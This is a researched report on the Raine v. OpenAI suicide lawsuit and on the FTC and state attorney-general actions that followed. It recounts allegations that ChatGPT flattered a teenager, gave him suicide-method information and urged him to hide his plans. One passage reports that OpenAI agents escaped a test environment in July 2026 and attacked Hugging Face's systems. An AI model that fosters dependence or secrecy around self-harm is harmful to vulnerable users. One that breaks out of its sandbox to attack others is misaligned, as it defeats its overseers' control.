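# Raine v. OpenAI, the FTC's companion-chatbot inquiry and pressure from state attorneys general

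## The Raine lawsuit and the officials with power over OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025 (case CGC-25-628528). Within three weeks, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the chief legal officers of those states, had written to OpenAI's board. In the same period, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, had ordered seven companies to report on their companion chatbots, which can act as a friend or confidant. The timing makes these actions look like responses to the lawsuit. How far they were depends on what the Raines put on the public record and what each official already had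 the power to do.

### What the Raines allege

The defendants are OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit that governed the organisation), two of its subsidiaries, the chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whom the Raines have yet to name. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), by Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, brings seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, which makes a maker liable for a defective product even if it was not careless; one concerns ChatGPT's design and the other the lack of warnings. Two negligence claims also concern the design and the lack of warnings. The fifth claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general also enforces. A wrongful-death claim covers the parents' own loss, and a survival action covers what Adam suffered before he died. The Raines want damages, a court order requiring safeguards for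 minors and other vulnerable users, and a jury trial.

By the Raines' account, Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for schoolwork in geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he brought up suicide. He and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The Raines allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods, and that when he wrote that he wanted someone at home to notice his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep them hidden.

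Their lawyers trace all this to the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Its memory, on by default, stored personal details, and it produced humanlike expressions of empathy and offers to keep talking. It was also prone to sycophancy, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users even when that was harmful. The lawyers argue that together these features fostered dependence and pushed Adam's family aside. They also allege that OpenAI intended the dependence because it kept people using the product. Evidence of that intent would have to come from OpenAI's internal documents and its staff's testimony, since the chat logs only record the conversations.

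The allegation that OpenAI failed to step in rests on more concrete material. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. No conversation ended as a result, and nobody alerted his parents. Yet ChatGPT would refuse outright to reproduce a copyrighted book. That comparison could help the Raines under California law, which treats a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, it helps a plaintiff to show that a safer design was feasible. The analogy is imperfect, since refusing to reproduce a book does the user little harm, whereas cutting off a suicidal teenager could leave him more alone. But the Raines also fault OpenAI for building nothing that would notify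 parents or require a handover to human help.

The lawyers allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and so squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also cite test results that OpenAI published in August 2025 with its next model, GPT-5. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 percent of the time when testers asked single questions, but 73.5 percent of the time in conversations of several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with one-off prompts, although people like Adam used it in long conversations.

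The family amended its complaint on 22 October 2025. *Amended Complaint* (2025), a one-page summary from the family's side, accuses OpenAI of twice removing suicide-prevention safeguards before Adam's death to increase engagement. The new pleading also changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. This matters mainly for punitive damages, which California law reserves for malice, oppression or fraud. According to guidelines quoted by TIME, OpenAI's July 2022 instructions for training the model called for a refusal when a user raised self-harm. Before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the company rewrote them so that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", while still forbidding it to encourage self-harm. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told TIME that this was an "intentional decision" to put engagement first. The guidelines show that the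 policy changed but don't establish the motive, since a company might also have concluded that a flat refusal is a poor way to treat someone in distress.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first responded publicly on the Tuesday the suit was filed, with a blog post about helping people in difficulty, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which is close to what the Raines say went wrong.

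OpenAI's formal answer, filed on 25 November 2025, conceded much less. The company called the death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, referring him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", according to a longer version of the report in Insurance Journal (2025). They added that Adam had told ChatGPT he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

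OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm and require users to agree not to treat the output as a sole source of truth. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the passage in which the company attributed the harm, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised to start with the facts, argue its case respectfully and treat private information with care. The Decoder reported that the company also said it would have to bring out "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal because, in its view, the family had quoted selected excerpts.

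Much of this does not contradict the family's account. The Raines describe replies that added crisis resources and then continued with the subject, so both sides can be right about the referrals and still disagree about how much a referral helps when the conversation continues. The misuse argument looks weaker. Under California law, manufacturers are expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is not hard to foresee a teenager confiding in a chatbot that answers warmly at any hour. Causation is the more serious obstacle for the parents, and the complete set of conversations, which would help most in judging it, is not public.

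### Where the case stands in December 2026

In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven other ChatGPT cases asked for coordination, a California procedure in which one judge manages similar lawsuits from several counties while each keeps its own plaintiffs and claims. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it.

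Coordination immediately delayed the cases. Murphy stayed them all until a coordination trial judge took over, and barred motions over discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) and further challenges to the pleadings. The two sides still had to confer about evidence already requested. The order made OpenAI's own scheduled motion for a stay unnecessary.

In October 2026 the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits, which the organisation expected to join the coordinated proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

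A central dispute in all of these lawsuits is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so strict product liability does not apply. The families answer that choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are design defects like any other. If OpenAI wins the point, the Raines' first two claims fail, but they could still try to prove negligence, which requires showing that the company did not take reasonable care. As of early December 2026, no trial date, settlement or ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product appears to be public in *Raine*. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Nisa Khan described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. With no verdict fifteen months after the filing, any influence the case has had on officials has come from its allegations and the attention they drew.

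### What the FTC and the states can compel

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act gives the FTC one of its two main ways of demanding information. The agency can order companies to file written reports answering specific questions about their business and practices, even if it does not suspect any of them of breaking the law. A 6(b) study has no specific law-enforcement purpose and usually produces a public report. Companies must comply or risk daily fines and a court case, but the order cannot make them change their chatbots.

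The FTC uses a civil investigative demand, which the press often calls a subpoena, in a law-enforcement investigation. It can require a company that may have engaged in unfair or deceptive practices to provide documents, written answers and sworn testimony. The investigation can end in a complaint and a binding order. A study can also lead to an investigation, because the agency may act on what it learns from the reports.

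States have their own consumer-protection laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, which the state attorney general enforces. In most states, the attorney general can demand documents before suing. A successful suit can lead to an injunction, a penalty for each violation, and refunds for consumers. The attorney general can sue without representing an injured person. In its 2026 complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office relied on its authority to enforce the state's statute "in the public interest".

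A state also doesn't generally have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the issue OpenAI has fought hardest against the Raines. The state can argue instead that the company misled people about how safe the product was. When eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, Bernard and Hendrix identified that as their primary charge.

State attorneys general also supervise charities, an older power and, for OpenAI in the late summer of 2025, the more urgent one. A nonprofit has no shareholders to object if its directors stray from its purpose, so the law gives the attorney general that role. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. It is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of both Delaware and California had authority over it. They can examine a charity's records and ask a court to block a deal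 that would divert its assets from its charitable purpose.

Both officials were then reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization, the plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. OpenAI wanted to close the deal without a court fight, which gave the two officials leverage that no other regulator had at the time. They could press for safety commitments without first proving that the company had broken any law.

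The Raines cannot make the FTC or a state attorney general investigate OpenAI. A judgment in their case would bind only the parties, and neither the FTC nor any state is one. Officials could therefore proceed even if the family lost, and a private settlement would not give up a state's claims. Officials can, however, find facts, or at least detailed allegations, in the lawsuit. An investigator who reads about the 377 flagged messages knows to ask what OpenAI's staff did with such flags. The allegation that the company gave up its safety mission is secondary in a product-liability case but central to what a charity supervisor has to protect, and California and Delaware supervised the nonprofit that the Raines sued.

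A complaint is one side's account. An official who wants the sealed transcripts, or the internal records behind the testing schedule, has to either use the state's or the agency's own powers to get them or persuade the court to open them. Florida's lawyers said in their complaint that the office had investigated the matters itself.

The attorneys general were already very concerned about chatbots and children before the Raines sued, mostly because of another company. This timing also matters in judging the suit's influence.

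| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. |
| 25 August | The attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions send AI companies the multistate letter, a warning about children's safety. |
| 26 August | The Raines sue OpenAI, which publishes its post on safeguards the same day. |
| 5 September | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI's board about safety. |
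| 11 September | The FTC issues 6(b) orders to seven companies, including OpenAI. |

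## The first letters from attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

### The multistate letter of 25 August

Republican and Democratic attorneys general from 44 states and territories signed the multistate letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published. The signatories included Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware. The letter is dated 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines filed their complaint, so their lawsuit cannot have prompted it.

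The address list has 13 names: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies, Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity, Replika and xAI. Press accounts tend to give a lower number, such as the 12 in Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death*, probably because Luka makes Replika.

News about Meta prompted the letter. The attorneys general wrote that, according to internal documents, Meta had cleared its chatbots to flirt and engage in "romantic roleplay" with children as young as eight. They said they were "uniformly revolted" and that the conduct appeared to violate their criminal laws. Many of them had already written to Meta in May about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexualized content. The attorneys general also cited two earlier lawsuits to show that the problem extended beyond Meta. In one, against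 Google, the plaintiff alleged that a sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide. The other concerned a Character.AI chatbot that had allegedly suggested a teenager should kill his parents.

Officials were therefore already thinking about chatbots and suicide before they could have read the Raines' complaint. They were not yet paying much attention to OpenAI, which they included among the recipients but did not accuse of anything specific.

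The attorneys general warned of enforcement but set no deadline, listed no safeguards and asked the companies no questions. They urged the companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator". They argued that children are consumers to whom companies owe a duty because they profit from children's engagement, and that conduct unlawful for a person is not excusable because a machine does it. They admitted that government watchdogs had been too slow with social media, and closed with "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." Such a warning has some legal use even without demands, since a company that has received it will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

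Replika told 404 Media that it shared the officials' commitment to protecting children. Meta declined to comment, according to *Attorneys general warn OpenAI, other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, an Associated Press report in The Tribune. Meta had recently introduced controls meant to stop its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide or inappropriate romance with teenagers.

### The letter of 5 September to OpenAI's board

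Eleven days later Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI alone, sending their letter to the board of directors, which is responsible for the nonprofit's mission. They had met the company's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware, earlier that week and told the lawyers "in the strongest terms that safety is a non-negotiable priority", according to a news story that Awesome Capital reposted as *States warn OpenAI of ‘serious concerns’ with chatbot* (2025).

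This time the deaths were central. The two officials cited the "heartbreaking death by suicide of one young Californian" who had talked at length with an OpenAI chatbot, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They concluded that OpenAI's safeguards "did not work", as quoted in The Tribune. They did not name Adam Raine there, but the description fits him, and the lawsuit, filed ten days before the letter, had made OpenAI's part in the story a public controversy. Of the official actions in these weeks, this letter has the clearest link to the family's case.

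Bonta and Jennings relied on their authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, whereas the 44 attorneys general had relied on consumer-protection law. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* quotes them as saying that the nonprofit's recapitalization plan "is subject to review" to protect its mission and beneficiaries. They argued that OpenAI needed adequate safety measures "to not harm" before it could benefit humanity, so safe deployment was already an obligation under its charitable mission. They said it would be "required and enforced by our respective offices".

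The argument did not require the attorneys general to prove causation. It was enough that the directors of a charity appeared to be neglecting its purpose. The theory might have been harder to use in court, since judges usually give directors wide latitude in deciding how to pursue a mission. But OpenAI wanted to stay out of court, and Miller (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, read the letter as a warning that the transition could be in jeopardy.

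Bonta and Jennings asked OpenAI for information about its safety precautions and governance, and for immediate remedial steps, according to the Particle.news summary *California, Delaware AGs Warn OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety for Youth*. They also urged the company to "amplify safety" during the talks over its restructuring. They do not appear to have prescribed a particular safeguard, such as ending a conversation or alerting a parent.

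Some coverage made the lawsuit look more influential than it was. The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* opens with Bonta investigating OpenAI "after parents blamed the company" for their son's suicide. But that investigation concerned the restructuring, and The Markup (2025) had reported on it in January, three months before Adam died.

### OpenAI's response

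OpenAI announced its main concession on 2 September, before the letter arrived. Parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenager's, apply age-appropriate rules to the chatbot's behaviour, and receive a notification when the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress. The Raines fault OpenAI for not having built a nearly identical notification.

The order of events makes the lawsuit a more likely cause of the announcement than the letter, though not the only possible one. The Wilmington meeting took place the same week as the announcement, and OpenAI's lawyers may well have known what the two officials were going to raise. The company had also received the multistate letter a week earlier.

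Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, replied on the day of the letter. He said the company was heartbroken by the deaths and "fully committed" to addressing the attorneys general's concerns. Later in September, Bonta met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Fidji Simo, its head of applications.

On 23 September Bonta described that meeting to Bloomberg News, in an interview carried by Insurance Journal as *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). On 5 September he had expressed "extreme dismay" at OpenAI's approach to safety, but he now said he was "encouraged" and felt that Altman was "authentically committed" to dealing with the problems. He also named Adam Raine, called his death avoidable, and said OpenAI had to work out how it happened "and make sure it doesn't happen again".

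Bonta wanted OpenAI to verify its users' ages. The company was instead building software to predict them, which is a weaker safeguard, though it agreed that teenagers should have different standards of privacy and freedom from adults. Bonta acknowledged that OpenAI had a motive besides user safety for making these changes, because he and Jennings were still reviewing its restructuring. An official reviewing such a deal can quickly get a meeting with the company's chief executive, but it's harder for him to tell whether the company will keep its commitments after the deal closes.

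### What California and Delaware obtained in October

Both offices let the recapitalization go ahead on 28 October 2025. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would "not be in court opposing" it, and Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) had set out its terms in a memorandum of understanding signed with OpenAI on 27 October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same commitments.

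Under the most unusual term, the new corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on "safety and security issues". The rule is part of the corporation's certificate of incorporation. A director who voted to release a risky model because investors needed the revenue would break it.

The Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors that oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models, stays with the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the new corporation effectively gives the committee the right to approve safety and security actions. The committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the corporation's board meetings but not sit on its board.

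Other terms of the memorandum concern control and supervision:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on its board. |
| Independence | A majority of the corporation's directors are independent of management, as judged by the corporation's own board. |
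| Notice | California's attorney general gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its rights or a move out of the state. |
| Meetings | Senior staff of the corporation are available to the attorney general quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. |
| Reporting | The corporation reports publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. |

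The agreement addresses teenagers in only one sentence, which says OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. The sentence sets no deadline or standard and lists no measures, and the word "continue" implies that OpenAI was already complying when it signed. The company could probably satisfy it by keeping the parental controls it had announced in September.

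The Delaware statement probably contains the same sentence on teenagers as California's, although Jennings did not mention them in her list of commitments. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former OpenAI staff, lawyers and advocates who had opposed the restructuring, matched the two documents paragraph by paragraph in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). California's paragraphs 11 and 13 correspond to Delaware's 9 and 11, so Delaware's paragraph 10 falls where California has the clause on teenagers.

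The memorandum is binding, and neither side can end it alone. San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raines are suing, would hear any dispute over it. Bonta did not give up any other claims against OpenAI by signing, so he could still sue the company under consumer-protection law.

### How much of this answered the deaths

Most of these terms date back to well before August 2025. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024. By her account, she aimed from the start to put the safety mission ahead of financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and see that the nonprofit was treated fairly. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The company dropped it in May 2025, after discussions with both offices and pressure from outside groups.

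OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan to Bonta in a letter of 15 May, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The newsletter Obsolete, which obtained the letter, reported that the plan already allowed the nonprofit to fire the corporation's directors. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for offering this power. Not For Private Gain cite a Financial Times report from February 2025 that the company was considering such powers as a defence against a takeover bid by Elon Musk.

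The committee's power to stop a release was older still. In February, OpenAI (2025) had described it in an update on its voluntary safety commitments as authority "to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The memorandum traces the committee's authority to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, the month Adam began using ChatGPT, by his parents' account. So the committee appears to have had much the same powers throughout the months of conversations the Raines describe, and ChatGPT stayed on the market unchanged in the respects they complain of. The attorneys general made the committee's power more permanent. OpenAI had been free to take it away, but now has to give California notice of any material change.

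The clause on teenagers is therefore the term most likely to have come from the deaths. None of Jennings's three aims specifically concerned young users, and the clause makes little sense in a corporate restructuring except as a response to the events of that summer. The origin of the rule that directors may consider only the mission is harder to establish. The rule follows directly from Jennings's first aim, but the two offices may have won it, or its strict wording, because the deaths had made it awkward for OpenAI to argue about safety. There seems to be no public draft from before the lawsuit that would settle the point.

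The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) gave more weight to the longer history, describing a year-and-a-half investigation and concessions on charitable assets, safety and keeping the company in California. The Raine case gave the two attorneys general a concrete example of what could go wrong and a reason to press harder, but it did not set their agenda.

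### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Almost everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the corporation's board, and much of the criticism is that the people meant to check the business are also running it. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," said Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation in a CalMatters report republished as San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told the same reporters that the safety committee needed more independence to be effective.

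Not For Private Gain was more favourable, which carries some weight because it had opposed the plan. It still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 proposal. Under that proposal, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that gave money to good causes, and the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their authority over the business.

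The coalition also found weaknesses that are easy to miss in the official announcements. With two-thirds of the vote, shareholders too can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, so investors could remove a director they considered too devoted to the mission. The resolution that defines the safety committee's powers is not public. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so it too has a reason to prefer speed. A few part-time directors cannot realistically supervise a company with thousands of employees without their own staff.

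These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Not For Private Gain mainly compared the outcome with OpenAI's first proposal, while Weissman looked at how the nonprofit had behaved. The legal powers are real, and better than the ones OpenAI first offered. But the nonprofit's record supports Weissman's doubts about whether anyone will use them against the company's commercial interests.

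For a family like the Raines, much depends on what counts as a "safety and security issue". Launching a model before testing is finished surely counts. The phrase less obviously covers the choices at the centre of their complaint, such as how warmly ChatGPT replies or how much it remembers about a lonely user. OpenAI could classify those choices as ordinary product design, and its directors would then be free to weigh them against revenue.

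### What the two offices have done since

OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. That meant two of the 11 directors did not also serve on the corporation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by advocates published a year after the agreement, called this the bare minimum. It also criticized OpenAI for dissolving safety teams and wrongly stated that the memorandum obliges the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly. Not For Private Gain had recommended a staffing requirement, but the agreement omits it, so the attorneys general have less to enforce than the advocates suppose.

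Both offices also worked on children's safety outside the restructuring. On 12 September 2025, Bonta endorsed a California bill, AB 1064, citing the young Californian's death. The bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In November, Bonta and Jennings joined a coalition of 36 attorneys general who asked Congress not to override state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

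Bonta's toughest action against OpenAI came a year later and concerned cybersecurity, not the deaths of ChatGPT users. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

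In his latest step on companion chatbots, Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general on 24 November 2026 opposed Character.AI's plan to auction its platform together with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

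Jennings said in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if the public interest required it. As of early December 2026, she does not appear to have taken OpenAI to court, and neither office appears to have publicly invoked the clause on teenagers.

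## The FTC's decision to study companion chatbots first

The FTC had no OpenAI deal to approve, so it lacked the leverage that Bonta and Jennings had. It could open a law-enforcement investigation or begin by studying the industry. On 11 September 2025, six days after the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board, the FTC announced a study. Its 6(b) orders required Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to file written reports. The commission, which had no Democratic members at the time, voted 3-0 to issue the orders (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

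Instagram belongs to Meta, so the orders reached six corporate groups, most of which run general chatbots or social networks. The multistate letter had also gone to smaller businesses that specialise in companion chatbots, including Chai AI, Nomi AI and the maker of Replika. The FTC sent them no orders, but it added Snap, which has a chatbot in Snapchat. The FTC would therefore learn more about services that many teenagers already use than about products built for attachment, apart from Character Technologies' Character.AI.

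The FTC (2025) dated its cover letters 10 September. Each company had 45 days from service of the order to respond, which put the deadline in late October. A company official had to swear to the answers, and a false report could bring penalties.

### What the companies had to report

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), a template for all seven companies, contains 23 numbered demands. Most cover a period starting in January 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November.

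The FTC defines an AI companion product as a program that uses generative AI and "can simulate human-like communication between the User and the program". As examples, the FTC lists offering "emotional support; social, educational, or professional advice or services; or entertainment". The definition depends on what the program can do, not on how the company markets it. ChatGPT easily meets this definition. Adam Raine's parents say he used it for both educational help and emotional support.

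The order's definition is broader than the description in the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*, which authorized the study. In the resolution, the commissioners also described companions as simulating "interpersonal relationships," an element the order's definition omits. If the order had included it, OpenAI might have argued that ChatGPT is a general assistant and doesn't simulate such relationships.

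The FTC required each company to report its monthly revenue from each product, divided by source and by users' age, and any link it had drawn between revenue and how much people used the product. The FTC also demanded plans for making chat sessions longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors. Companies had to report the minutes people spent with the chatbot each day and month, at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles, with separate figures for children under 13, teenagers, young adults and people 25 or older. The 95th percentile gives a better idea of how much the heaviest users of each age rely on a chatbot than an average, which would hide someone who used ChatGPT as much as Adam allegedly did.

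Such records could help the Raines show that OpenAI fostered dependence on purpose. But the family may not see them, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

For each version of a chatbot with materially different features, the company had to describe the safety assessments it did before release and give the release date and the job title of whoever approved it. Full answers from OpenAI would show whether it rushed the testing of GPT-4o, as the Raines' lawyers allege. The FTC asked which safeguards each company had considered or tested, before and after release, and why it had rejected any of them. Companies also had to report any safeguards they had removed after release, which bears on the Raines' later allegation that OpenAI removed some.

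The FTC also required companies to account for each reply they had associated with harm and each user message that broke their rules, with the date, the user's age group and any action they took. OpenAI argues in court that Adam broke its terms of use. If he did, his messages appear to fall within this requirement, and OpenAI had to tell the FTC what it did about them.

The FTC asked about every method a company had used or considered for checking or estimating users' ages, and what happened when a user's messages suggested that a child was writing. Companies had to count complaints by month and age group and hand over copies of the complaints with identifying details removed. They also had to produce all documents about concerns that employees, agents or contractors had raised over harm, parental controls or personal data.

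Sexual content is the only kind of harmful conversation that the FTC's orders ask about separately. Companies had to explain how they decided whether to allow sexual conversations with minors and report how common those conversations were. The orders mention suicide only in their definition of a safeguard, which gives automated referrals to suicide-prevention services as one example. Companies still had to report on suicide, because the FTC defines a negative impact as "any actual or potential adverse effect" of a chatbot's replies, design or use. But the emphasis on sexual content suggests that the reports about Meta's chatbots and children influenced the FTC more than the Raine case did.

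### How much the Raine case had to do with it

Melissa Holyoak, one of the three commissioners, had already said in a speech on 22 April that the FTC should study technologies that may affect children's privacy and safety, "such as AI chatbots" (Holyoak, 2025, *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy*). She spoke eleven days after Adam died and four months before his parents sued.

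Holyoak was more specific at an FTC workshop on 4 June, where she called for a 6(b) report on companion chatbots (Holyoak, 2025, *Protecting Children and Teens in the Attention Economy*). She cited reports that some chatbots had influenced young users to commit suicide or harm themselves or others. Her sources included coverage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. She also noted that suicide rates among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose 62 percent from 2007 to 2021. That rise predates ChatGPT, so it helps explain her concern but is not evidence against chatbots. After the workshop, the law firm Perkins Coie said such a study might well follow.

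The press had reported the FTC's plan by 4 September. According to PYMNTS's *FTC to Question Tech Companies About Risks Around AI-Powered Chatbots*, The Wall Street Journal reported that the study would focus on children's mental health and that the White House had approved it. Insurance Journal's *FTC to Review AI Chatbot Risks With Focus on Privacy Harms* (2025), a Bloomberg story, described a plan to question the companies behind the nine largest consumer chatbots.

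The Raines' suit was then nine days old. Officials are unlikely to have come up with the study and got the White House to agree in that time, though the publicity may have hurried them. For context, Bloomberg's reporters mentioned the Raine suit, whereas the Reuters story *FTC prepares to grill AI companies over impact on children, WSJ reports* (Varghese, Sriram and Lamba, 2025) discussed Meta's chatbot rules and did not mention the family.

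Only one of the five documents the FTC released with the study names the Raines:

| Document | Harms described | Raine case |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution authorizing the study | Instructions for dangerous or illegal acts, indecent role play, misuse of children's data | Not mentioned |
| Model order | Sexual content, and negative impacts in general | Not mentioned |
| Press release, with remarks by Chairman Andrew Ferguson | Effects on children and teenagers in general | Not mentioned |
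| Holyoak's statement | "Alarming interactions" with young users, inadequate protection despite employees' warnings | Not mentioned |
| Mark Meador's statement | Suicide, then sexualized chats | Opens with Adam's death and cites the complaint |

Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, took two of his details from the family's complaint and called them allegations. He wrote that Adam's case was "not an outlier" before turning to the reports about Meta and other companies. He also called chatbots "products like any other", meaning that their makers must obey consumer-protection law. OpenAI denies in court that ChatGPT is a product. His remark does not bind the judge, but it favours the families on that point.

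*Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak Regarding Issuance of Section 6(b) Orders* (2025) cited two newspaper reports from April and May about sexualized chats, along with Holyoak's own speeches. Ferguson said he wanted to protect children while keeping the United States "a global leader" in the industry.

The model order doesn't mention the lawsuit, but that means little, since a template for seven companies would be unlikely to name a lawsuit against one of them. The resolution is better evidence because the commissioners gave their reasons in it. They cited "media reports" and listed examples of harm. One example, instructions for "physically harmful acts", could include self-harm, but the commissioners did not mention suicide. Meador used the lawsuit as his main example, and it may have affected the study's timing, but Holyoak already had the idea for the study.

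### The case for studying first

Meador mainly argued that the FTC did not yet know enough about how chatbots behave. He cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are described as "poorly understood" and engineers are said to be often unable to explain why a model produced a particular reply. He concluded that the FTC had to find out whether and why chatbots behaved as the reports alleged. He wrote that the agency "should not hesitate to act" if later law-enforcement inquiries showed that a company had broken the law.

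The argument works better for some of the Raines' allegations than for others. It may be hard to explain why ChatGPT encouraged Adam to hide his plans, if it did. It should be much easier to learn what OpenAI did about his flagged messages, because that is a matter of staff and procedures that investigators could have asked the company about directly.

Holyoak also had a legal reason. In April she had said that the FTC should use its power over unfair practices only with sound economic theories of harm and "reliable empirical research". A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Comparable figures from several companies on use, complaints and safeguards would help the FTC judge both the injury and the benefits, and a lawsuit against one company could not supply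 them. The FTC would need less of this evidence for a deception case, which depends on whether a company misled people about its product.

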